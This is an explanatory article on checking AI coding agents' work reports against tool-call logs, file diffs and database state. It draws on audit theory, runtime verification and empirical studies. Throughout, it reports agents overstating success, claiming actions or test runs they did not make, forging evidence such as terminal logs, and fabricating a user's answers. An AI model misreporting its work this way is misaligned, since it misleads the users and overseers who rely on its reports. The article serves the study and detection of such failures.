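# Which claims by AI agents can be verified from logs, diffs and system state

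## An agent's report and the records it can be checked against

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks through software tools. It can run shell commands, edit files, operate a web browser or send requests to another program. When it stops working, it writes a report of what it did, usually a few paragraphs addressed to the person who set the task. A typical report includes statements about commands the agent ran, files it edited, tests that passed and effects the user can now expect. Each statement that someone could check is a claim. Some claims are easy to check because the work left evidence, such as a log of commands, a changed file or a row in a database. For others, such as a claim about why the agent preferred one repair to another, it is hard to say what would count as evidence.

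### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second piece of software, the harness, to act on anything. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model may respond with a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model ends the turn by producing a message for the user instead of another tool call.

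Each tool call leaves an entry with the tool's name, its arguments (such as the exact command and the folder to run it in) and an identifier. The result goes into the conversation under the same identifier. These entries, stored in order, form the tool-call log. The trajectory is the full recording of a run, which includes the log, the messages and any reasoning the model shows.

Tool calls also change the environment state, which consists of the files, database records, running processes and settings outside the conversation that an agent can affect. Checking this state shows whether the work was done. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

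In Bolin's example of a closing message, the agent tells the user that it has added the file they asked for. The model generates this message from its prompt, as it does all its text. An agent can list the folder before it reports, but the basic loop does not include this check or any other comparison of the message with the disk. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, so on a long run the model may describe its first steps from a condensed version of them.

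A record is any stored evidence about a run, such as the log, a comparison of files before and after, a database snapshot or a mail server's delivery list. Every record has a writer, the person or system that produces it and could omit or alter its entries. Records also differ in what they capture. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, points out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the resulting code.

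### Who relies on the report

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent while it ran. Most never looked for its reasoning, and those who opened the action log only glanced at it. They focused on reviewing the work afterwards but took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, or passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. One participant did read and approve every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the interviewers, and the developers tended to delegate small tasks that finished quickly, so habits may well differ elsewhere. However, the later and larger survey by Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the developers who said they carefully checked all or nearly all of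 the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely at what the agent was asking to do.

An agent that reads another agent's report may have only that report to read. Many harnesses let one agent start others, called subagents, for parts of a task. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for building such systems on Claude, a subagent's tool calls and results stay inside its own conversation. Only its final message goes back to the parent agent, which may summarize it again for the user. Similarly, an agent that resumes work in a fresh conversation depends on notes from earlier sessions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. They found at least one false or unsupported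 claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled.

Reports can also influence how developers train the next agent. Training relies on graders, which are programs or language models that score an attempt at a task, and a grader that looks only at the report's text can reward a good account of bad work. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists, and it can pass a language model that judges it as a whole. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested language models as judges of customer-service agents and found that they rated a run as more complete when it contained confident wording about success, regardless of what had happened in the database. *Learning What to Change* (2026) tested educational agents that also keep records on their learners. Before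 training, the agent's output passed the content check in 169 of 180 trials, but the environment ended in the right state in only 92.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, usually several times, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Agent World Model* (2026), for instance, a malformed tool call ends the attempt at once with a reward of −1, and an attempt that runs to its normal end is scored on the outcome of the task. *EnvFactory* (2026) computes the reward from the sequence of tool calls and the final state of the database, minus a penalty for needless length. None of these three terms depends on the agent's closing message, but a grader could use the same records to score it. Suppose two attempts repair a program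 equally well and the agent reports both times that all tests pass, but only one of the logs contains a test run. The grader could check for the run and subtract a fixed amount from the reward of the attempt without one. Over many such comparisons, the model would less often claim that tests pass without having run them.

### Four questions about a claim

Someone who calls a report wrong may mean that the claim was false, that the records don't support it, that the agent didn't believe it, or that the task failed. Often only some of these are true.

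An agent can fail at its task and report the failure accurately. Advani separates two endings of failed customer-service runs. In one, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. This is a false success, a report of completion that the environment state contradicts. In the other, the agent writes that it cannot apply an override, or hands the customer over to a human. The customer still does not get what they wanted, but they know it and can try something else.

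An agent can also do the work it reports but miscount the result. In one of the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent created and committed four new files, each for one pending item of work, and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The folder actually held 10. When the user asked about the jump, the agent recounted and then had to correct the number in the project's state file as well.

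A narrow claim can also be true when the larger task goes badly. *AgentSWE* (2026) has coding agents build other agents, then tests the finished agents on cases withheld during development. A failure on those cases is not by itself evidence against the builder's report of its own testing during development.

An agent's claim can be true even if the agent never checked it. In *AgentSWE*, one builder, the model GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that the final version of its program produced the required output for both development cases. The trajectory contains runs of earlier versions but none of the file it delivered. The program may have worked, but the builder had not tested it.

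Whether an agent believed its claim is hard to establish, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to believe something. A rough substitute is to check what evidence the model had in its prompt when it wrote the claim. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts 184 cases in which an agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success, although the work had silently missed something. In 93 of them the passing run was the project's own test suite, and in the rest it was a script the agent had written itself or a narrower selection of tests. In all these cases the agent had some evidence for its claim but was mistaken. If an agent instead reports a test run that its own trajectory shows it never made, it is overclaiming, and a faulty test cannot explain the false report. This distinction matters to whoever has to decide whether to fix the tests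 or the agent, though a user who relied on the result may not care about it.

Of the four questions, stored evidence most directly answers whether a claim is supported. It can also answer whether the claim is true, but only to the extent that the evidence covers it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, defines three verdicts for claims that organizations make about their agents, and they also apply to claims that agents make about their own work. A claim is supported if the records establish it, contradicted if they establish that it is false, and undecidable if they do neither. An undecidable claim may still be true. For example, an agent may truthfully report that it sent no email on Tuesday, but the claim is undecidable if the only mail log for that day is lost. Zhao requires an audit that reaches this verdict to name the missing record, which tells the next person what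 to look for.

### An invented report

An invented case shows how many kinds of claim fit into one short report. A company's bookkeeping program stores invoices in a database and displays them in a ledger. Some invoices are missing from the ledger, and the company asks an agent to restore them. The program reads invoice dates with a function called `parse_date`, which turns a written date into a form that software can sort and compare. The agent works for a while and returns a report with eleven claims:

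1. I ran migration 0042.
2. I changed `parse_date` in `dates.py`.
3. All 212 tests pass.
4. Invoice 118 now shows in the ledger.
5. Finance has been emailed.
6. No other table was changed.
7. Every caller of `parse_date` is updated.
8. The backup taken beforehand can be restored.
9. The `parse_date` change fixed the missing invoices.
10. The nightly job will not run slower.
11. I chose this fix because it was the smallest.

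Claims 1 and 2 are about the agent's own actions. The agent says it ran migration 0042, a numbered script that changes the structure or contents of a database, and edited the program's source code in `dates.py`. Claim 3 gives the result of the project's automated tests, small programs that each check whether a piece of the software does what it should. Claim 4 is about the environment state as a bookkeeper would see it on the screen. Claim 5 is about a message to people outside the program, in the finance department.

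Claim 6 covers every table of data in the database and rules out changes to any table the repair didn't need. Claim 7 covers every caller of `parse_date`, meaning every piece of code in the program that uses the function. Overlooking a single table or caller would make that claim false.

In claim 8, the agent says that the backup, a copy of the database from before the repair, would restore the old data if the company needed it, which nobody has yet had to do. In claim 9, the agent credits an edit with the repair, though it also reports a migration. Claim 10 is a forecast of how long the program's nightly job will take. Claim 11 gives the agent's reason for its choice and includes a simpler claim about the code, that no smaller fix was available.

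The agent reports the task's success only indirectly, in claim 9, which presupposes that the missing invoices are back. The company asked for all of them, but the agent names only number 118.

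## What a record can settle in principle

Whether a record can settle one of these eleven claims depends on what the record captures and on the claim's logical form. A single log entry can show that the agent ran a migration, but not that it left every other table alone. Zhao proves several results of this kind for claims about many actions. Runtime verification, an older field, studies the closely related problem of what an observer can conclude about a program after watching it for a limited time.

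### What a claim has to specify

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy the actions should meet, including its version; the actions and period the claim covers; the required records, which must be obtainable from named writers; and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

Claim 6 in the invoice report, "No other table was changed", fails it too, because it leaves unclear which tables the repair was supposed to touch and whether a change by another program during the same hour would count. A checkable version might be "Between the start and the end of the run, the agent's database account changed no table except `invoices` and `ledger`." The record would be the database server's own log of changes. Under the decision rule, one change to any other table from that account would make the claim false.

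Records contradict a claim that every action met a policy if they establish that at least one action broke it. If the breach is an omission, such as an approval that nobody gave, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period. Records support the claim only if there is evidence that they captured every action it covers and all of those actions met the policy.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao builds on, assesses one action at a time and can reach a verdict once that action's required fields are present. A claim about many actions also needs evidence that none of them went unrecorded. Financial auditors make the same distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded).

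### Two histories with the same records

Zhao's proofs assume a simple model. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A world is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

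The central lemma states that if two worlds have identical records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule uses only the records, so it gives the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

Suppose the agent in the invoice example made its repair by running a script, and the tool-call log is the only record. The script might change only the invoices, or it might also update the customer table and print the same output. The log entry would be the same in both cases, so the log cannot settle claim 6, even if nobody has tampered with it.

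The coverage corollary generalizes this example. Suppose that in every world one more violating action could take place without changing any independent record that the rule uses. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". If it did so in a world where the claim is false, the verdict would be wrong. If it did so in a world where the claim is true, one more such action, left out of the audited party's own records, would make the claim false without changing the records, so by the lemma the verdict should have been "undecidable".

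A single exception is enough to contradict a claim about all of an agent's actions, whereas supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any exception. Zhao's proposition deals with policies that require a grant, a recorded permission, for each action. If the records show an action and a complete grant log has no grant covering it, the claim that every action complied with the policy is false, whatever else happened.

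The other two corollaries concern records that look like good evidence. Some policies require a person to approve each action together with its details, such as the recipient of an email. A sound rule cannot return "supported" for such a policy if the independent records lack this approval for even one action, because the same records could exist if nobody had given it. Logs can easily omit these details. In a draft internet standard for agents that Zhao examines, the minimum log fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

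The integrity corollary is about signatures and hash chains, in which each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. They can authenticate entries and expose later edits, but they cannot make up for missing coverage, because they remain valid when an action was never logged. All three corollaries state only necessary conditions. Supporting a claim may require more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

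### "It happened"

Claim 1, "I ran migration 0042", has the opposite asymmetry. It is true if at least one event of a certain kind took place, so one genuine log entry supports it. Contradicting it requires a log that would have shown the migration if it had run. *AgentLTL* (2026) automates checks of this form on an agent's trace. In one example, it checks that the agent called the file-reading tool, that it searched before giving the final answer, and that every entity in the answer appears in some tool result. Of two traces with equally correct answers, one passes all three checks and the other fails all three.

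If, as Zhao assumes, the audited party never invents an action, every action in the log happened. The assumption is reasonable for the claims in Zhao's examples, because a firm that says a person approves every external email has little to gain from logging an unapproved email that it never sent. It is weakest for agents' claims about their own work, because an invented log entry for a migration or a test run would make an agent's report look better.

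If the agent can log actions that never happened, an entry for the migration could mean that the migration ran or only that the agent wrote the entry. Claim 1 is therefore undecidable when the agent's log is the only record. Zhao's proposition fails in the same way if the agent's log is the evidence that an action took place or that the agent took it. In Zhao's example of an unapproved email, the mail gateway shows the delivery, but an entry in the agent's log ties the email to the agent. The proposition still holds if independent records establish both the action and who took it.

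The lemma and the corollaries still hold without the assumption, because they limit what a sound rule can conclude, and allowing more possible worlds can only tighten those limits. The model already allows one kind of invention, since the proof about approvals includes worlds in which the audited party has recorded an approval that nobody gave.

In a typical agent, the harness writes the tool-call log, so a model that invents a test run in its report does not create a log entry for it. But if the agent's commands can reach where the harness stores the log, the agent may be able to alter it. Checking claim 1 therefore requires a log outside the agent's reach or a second record that the agent cannot edit, such as a list of completed migrations. The log entry should also include the command's result, because a migration may have started and then stopped with an error.

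### "It did not happen" and "all of them"

A claim that something did not happen is also a claim about all events of some kind. For example, "no other table was changed" means the same as "every change was to a permitted table". Checking such a claim involves inferring that there was no other change because the record shows none. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named this step the closed-world assumption in 1978, in work on databases. It treats any fact that does not follow from the database as false. Travellers make the same assumption when a timetable lists no Sunday flight to a city and they conclude that there is none. Without it, they would not know whether there was one.

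Inferring from a missing entry that an event didn't happen is only as reliable as the record is complete, and a record can be more complete for some kinds of event than for others. A database server's log may contain every change made through the server but miss one made by replacing the database file on disk. Zhao counts a missing grant as a violation only if the grant log is complete, which makes explicit the condition that the closed-world assumption depends on.

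Formal checking tools can implicitly treat a missing fact as false. Many of them use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) defines a state as a set of facts, and any fact outside the set is false. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), a standard monitor given only some of the facts judged one formula true and another false, although those facts justified neither verdict. The paper instead marks each observed fact as true or false and treats a missing fact as unknown, which made both verdicts inconclusive.

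Some claims can still be decided from an incomplete record if we know how it loses events. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) includes a model in which certain kinds of event may drop out silently, so a monitor has to allow for any number of lost events before each one that arrives. If database writes never drop out, a claim about writes alone is still decidable. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) calls a trace conditionally compliant if it would satisfy the rules once certain missing events or details were added. Such a finding isn't enough to support an agent's report, but it shows the reader which assumption to check.

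Even a very expressive rule can fail if the record is incomplete. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied formal monitors to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks and concluded that the monitors' value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

### "It will"

Claim 10, that the nightly job will not run slower, is about nights that have not been recorded yet. Work on runtime verification defines precisely how far the events so far can settle such a claim. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of such runs. A safety property rules out some bad event, and a run that violates it does so at a definite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness property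 requires some good event, and a run can always continue in a way that satisfies it, whatever has happened so far.

"The agent never deletes an invoice" is a safety property, while "the agent eventually stops" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it stops". A finite record can disprove the first part but never the second, because a program that is still running may stop later.

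Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts for a run that is still going on. The verdict is true if every infinite run that begins with the sequence observed so far satisfies the requirement, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

Suppose an agent is required to make a backup before any migration runs. The requirement is permanently violated if a migration comes first and permanently met if the backup does. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading here, because it could not distinguish a requirement that has been met from one that a later event may still break. Their reasoning has the same structure as Zhao's lemma, except that the unknown events are in the future instead of in gaps in the record.

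For some requirements, the verdict can never become conclusive. Under the first formal definition of monitorability, which Bauer credits to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, a requirement is monitorable after a finite record *u* if some finite continuation would make the verdict true or false. The later version that Bauer uses requires this for every possible *u*. "Every request will eventually be answered" does not meet this definition, because an overdue answer may still come and a new request may always go unanswered.

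Monitorability is a weak guarantee because it only means that a conclusive verdict remains possible. "The agent never deletes an invoice" is monitorable because a deletion would prove it false, but if the agent never deletes one, the verdict stays inconclusive forever. Other definitions are stricter, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) arranges several classes of monitorable properties in a hierarchy.

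The records cannot settle claim 10 when the agent writes its report. If the claim means that no future night will take longer than the job took before the repair, one slow night will contradict it, but no number of normal nights will confirm it. With an end date, such as "for the next thirty nights", a complete record of the thirty running times would settle it, because the claim would then concern a finished history. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) relies on the same point in a program that detects conflicts between agents sharing data. The program can decide from the trace whether an agent read the same item twice and got different values, because the trace is a completed list of operations.

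### "Because of"

A record of the run could contradict claim 9, that the `parse_date` change fixed the missing invoices, for instance by showing that the invoices were back before the agent edited the function. But even if the order of events fits, the record cannot support the claim. The log would be the same whether the migration alone restored the invoices or the edit was necessary. Those cases differ in what would have happened without the edit, and there was no run without it.

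Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, present a theory of requirements that relate several runs. The requirement "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" holds or fails for each run separately, so it corresponds to a set of permitted runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its possible runs is one of them. One example is the requirement that the average response time over all runs be below one second, which a single slow run does not settle. Another is noninterference, a secrecy requirement that commands from users with access to secret information have no effect on what other users observe. To check one run against it, a checker also needs the run that results when those commands are deleted. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also counts requirements about knowledge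 and robustness as hyperproperties.

A causal claim implies that deleting something would have made a difference, so it can be read as the opposite of noninterference. To check claim 9, someone could run the migration on two copies of the original database and program, making the edit in only one. If the invoices return only in the run with the edit, and nothing else varied between the runs, the edit made a difference. A third run, with the edit but no migration, would show whether the edit was enough by itself.

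### "My reason was"

Claim 11 is that the agent chose its fix because it was the smallest. Finding a smaller fix that works would disprove that it was the smallest, but the claim is also about why the model chose it. The same tool calls, edits and final message could occur whether the model chose the fix for its size or reproduced a familiar kind of repair regardless of size. By Zhao's lemma, the log, the changed files and the database are not enough to determine which happened.

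*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on runtime verification and language models, describes the same obstacle for monitors, which can observe a model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities, but not its full reasoning state. Zhao accepts a similar limit for people, since a grant log can show that a person approved an email but not what they understood at the time. Further runs could still provide some evidence about claim 11. If the agent often picks the larger of two working fixes when both are available to it, its stated reason becomes harder to believe.

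## Which claims turn out false in real coding sessions

Researchers have used transcripts that some developers publish of their sessions with coding agents to study which claims turn out false in ordinary work. Most of this evidence comes from cases where a user noticed something wrong, so it is more useful for identifying the kinds of false claims than for estimating how common they are.

### What developers complain about

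*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions in 1,639 software projects from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor and others from the command line. The study counts an episode of misalignment only if a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The language model GPT-5.4 extracted candidate episodes from each session, with quotations from the conversation. In a second pass it rejected candidates that their quotations did not support, and in a third it labelled the remaining 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

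In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work by claiming a success that did not happen, reporting an action it did not take, or overstating how much it had covered. In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete. The developer's next message was a database error caused by a missing column that the feature needed.

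Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but agents did not necessarily misreport more often. Over the same period, the total number of episodes per user message fell. If agents write less faulty code, false reports will make up more of the remaining episodes even if they are no more frequent. The mix of sessions also changed. Misreporting accounts for 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in editor sessions, and most of the command-line sessions come from the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

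The second pass rejected 13,778 candidates. In 35.68% of them, or about 4,900, the first pass had flagged an agent for not doing something that it may well have done. The tool calls and file edits that would show the work can happen outside the exported chat, so a checker that has only the transcript can miss them. The first pass had in effect made the closed-world assumption, treating anything missing from the transcript as if it hadn't happened.

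Public bug reports are another source of complaints. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They labelled 86 of these as deception, meaning the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. The fabrication label applies to 53 issues where the agent also forged evidence, such as a terminal log. In 50 issues, the agent confidently presented flawed or unverified work as sound. An issue can have several labels, and the labels describe the agent's output, not its intentions.

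In one of these issues, a developer had told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. According to the developer, the agent then claimed that it had reverted the file and that a comparison with the old version showed no changes, although the changes were still there. Al Hasan and Biswas rated nearly 60% of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. People are probably more likely to file an issue about a serious failure than a minor one, so the counts don't show how often these failures occur.

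### Eleven ways to be wrong

Yang and colleagues went back to the original transcripts for 1,221 of the annotations that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a claim only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims from 297 cases. Two authors compared each claim with the records of the work and could establish what was wrong with 339 of them. The other 56 remained unresolved, despite the agent's admission or correction, because the records did not establish the state of the work at the relevant time.

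The 339 claims fall into four categories and eleven subtypes. Overstated task success is the largest, with 235 claims (69.3%), followed by misreported observations with 45 (13.3%), faulty technical explanations with 42 (12.4%) and misattributed evidence with 28 (8.3%). Some claims belong to more than one category. The table gives one case for each subtype, with the record that exposed the error.

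| Category | Subtype and number of claims | What the agent reported | Record that exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | Completeness, 110 (32.4%) | All changes for a dropdown menu are in place | Source code of the page, where other controls still used text boxes |
| | Handling of conditions, 71 (20.9%) | A new search will show all serious findings, now that the default limit is 20,000 | Source code of the interface, which still asked for 100 |
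| | Intermediate results as proof, 56 (16.5%) | A plugin should start normally | The user's next attempt to start it, which hung |
| Misreported observations | Quantities, 11 (3.2%) | Pending items went from 6 to 14 | Directory listing with 10 files |
| | Action history, 13 (3.8%) | Seven places now have a tooltip | Search for uses of the tooltip, which found only an import in one of them |
| | Check outcomes, 21 (6.2%) | The code checker found everything clean | Later validation, which found a formatting error |
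| Misattributed evidence | Source, 3 (0.9%) | The user's snippet comes from the model selector | Source code of another component with matching markup |
| | Object, 13 (3.8%) | The requested card will show the reason for an error | Source code, which showed that the edit was to a different list |
| | Artifact state, 12 (3.5%) | A fix is already in a pull request | Merge time of the request, over an hour before the fix existed |
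| Faulty technical explanations | Causes, 25 (7.4%) | One audio component caused the silence | None that settled the cause, because no observation isolated the component |
| | Technical rules, 17 (5.0%) | A tool prints no completion message in a dry run | Output of a dry run that contained the message |

Agents rarely invented work in these cases. Only 13 claims misstated whether or when an action happened or what it changed, and even in the tooltip case the agent had built the tooltip and imported it into the right file. More often, the agent had edited the code or passed a test, then concluded more than the edit or test supported. For example, the plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a simulated client instead of the real services. A checker that only looked for the reported commands in the tool-call log would have found nothing wrong.

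Tests can pass without covering every case that an agent's claim includes. In one case, an agent had to give a database's new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. However, if a table's key already combined several columns, the program returned before creating the indexes. No test covered such a table, and someone had to read the source code to find the gap.

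These proportions depend on what users notice. A user sees at once that an application still hangs, but may never learn that an agent misread a count or blamed the wrong component for a bug that has since disappeared. The proportions also exclude errors that the agent did not admit. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of false claims than it appears to, and unnoticed errors may include kinds that are missing from the taxonomy.

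### A push to the wrong repository

In case r6748, the agent's work was meant for an existing pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. A pull request follows one branch, or line of work, in one copy of the repository, and its head is the latest commit, or saved set of changes, on that branch. This pull request's branch was in a fork, a separate copy of the repository made by an outside contributor.

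In one session, an agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository instead of to the contributor's fork, so the pull request received none of the changes. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

When the user questioned the report, the agent inspected the pull request's head and tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but the head did not move. The agent then found that it had been using the wrong repository, connected to the fork and pushed the merge there. Finally, it checked that the pull request pointed to the new commit and had no conflicts.

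The test output and the record of the first push were both genuine, but each would support only a narrower claim, such as "the tests pass" or "I pushed a branch". The claim that the pull request was done also depended on where the commit had gone. Checking it would require comparing the agent's commit with the head of the pull request. The agent could have done this before its first report, since it made much the same comparison at the end.

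Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the disputed report until the user and agent had finished dealing with it. The median case took three more user turns and 19 tool calls, while some long cases raised the means to 4.29 turns and 35.19 calls. Recorded response and execution time, which excludes the gaps before each new user message, had a median of 5.57 minutes and a mean of 12.71. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that difference may be annoyance at software that still didn't work.

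### How common the problem is

To measure how common unfaithful claims are without relying on complaints, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions. Tang and colleagues had also used SWE-chat as one of their two datasets. Yang and colleagues took one work report from each session that had one, which gave them 435 usable reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another checked the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (the 37.24% mentioned earlier), and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

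The label "unfaithful" applies if the evidence contradicts a claim or if the claim goes beyond what the records establish. In the code-checker case, the agent had filtered the program's output down to a line showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. That confirmed that the check had run but not that it had found no errors, so "all clean" was undecidable until the later validation contradicted it. The 37.24% therefore includes reports whose claims may have been true.

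The figure could also be too low. The annotators left a claim unresolved if the evidence was missing or did not show the relevant state, and they did not call a claim unfaithful just because there was no test. Reports with unresolved claims stayed in the total, so some of the 273 reports without an identified problem may contain errors that the annotators could not confirm. The logs also come from developers who chose to publish them, and Yang and colleagues do not present the result as a rate for all coding agents.

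A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organization Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's internal use, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. An agent oversells when its messages would leave a reasonable user with too favourable a picture, although it had the evidence for an accurate one. Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and the judge had to resolve doubts in the agent's favour. In one severe case, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool, which returned an empty answer to each. The agent made up the user's answers and saved them in a file of decisions for later agents to follow. Most of the errors in Yang and colleagues' taxonomy would probably not meet this standard,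 because the agent had at least some evidence for its claim.

False reports tend to exaggerate success. In the benchmark runs of *AgentSWE*, the record failed to support nine builder reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a checker with limited time should start with reports that claim success.

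Developers also publish figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's account of the card that Anthropic released that June, gives a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier model Sonnet 4.6. These rates depend on the situations the developer tests, so they are not comparable with the 37.24% from everyday sessions. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another account of the same card, describes failures from Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5, in which the model skipped verification steps that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

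### Checking claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the preceding trajectory. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records and returns a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, with evidence. It looks for the kinds of unfaithful claims listed in the taxonomy, such as a test result from a different version of the code. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same report and trajectory with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

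Both methods were tested on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. Precision is the share of flagged claims that the annotators also judged unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. The published percentages imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful, or about one in five.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
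|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 63 | 42 |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% | 195 | 78 |

In one report, the agent claimed that a list had infinite scroll, where more items load as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, but the baseline did not. In another report, the agent claimed that installing a project's packages had generated a particular file. The trajectory showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the installer normally creates this file, whereas FaithDetector flagged it. Such disagreements are about how much a checker may infer from a tool's usual behavior.

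FaithDetector's precision and recall cover only claims that the annotators could resolve. In everyday use, a detector would also meet claims that the records leave open, and FaithDetector can only label these "faithful" or "unfaithful". The scores do not measure how often it would give a confident verdict on such a claim.

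## Tool-call logs and claims about executed actions

Most of the errors Yang and colleagues found in coding sessions were about what the agent's work had achieved. Claims about actions, such as "I ran migration 0042", are easier to check because each tool call normally leaves an entry in the log. The checker still has to find the right entry, read all of it and know who wrote it.

### Matching a claim to a call

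A checker first works out which tool call would make the claim true. For claim 1 in the invoice report, this is a shell command that applies migration 0042 to the company's live database and finishes without an error. The checker then searches the log for calls to that tool and compares their arguments, especially the target, since the same command could have run on a test copy. If the claim implies an order or a number, the checker compares that too. For example, "the backup taken beforehand" in claim 8 requires a backup command before the migration in the log. Finally, the checker reads the result stored under the call's identifier.

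Suppose the log contains the four entries below. The live database is called `books`, and an exit code of 0 means the command finished without reporting an error.

| Entry | Command | Exit code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | `migrate 0042 --db books` | 1 | Could not lock table `invoices` |
| 22 | `migrate 0042 --db books --dry-run` | 0 | Would change 2 tables |
| 23 | `migrate 0042 --db books_test` | 0 | Applied 0042 |
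| 24 | `migrate 0042 --db books` | 0 | Applied 0042 |

A text search for the command finds all four entries, but only entry 24 supports the claim. If the log contained only entry 21, the agent would be reporting a failed call as a success. If it contained only entry 22, the agent would have misread the result of a dry run, which lists the changes a migration would make without making them. If it contained only entry 23, the agent would have made the call with a different argument and changed the test copy. If it contained none of these entries, the agent might never have made the call. Clearer output from the migration tool could prevent the agent from misreading a dry run, but not from inventing a call.

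The checker also has to decide what "ran" means. Entry 21 shows that the agent started the migration, which is literally enough to support the claim, but most readers would expect it to have finished. The error doesn't prove that nothing changed, because some actions take effect despite an error.

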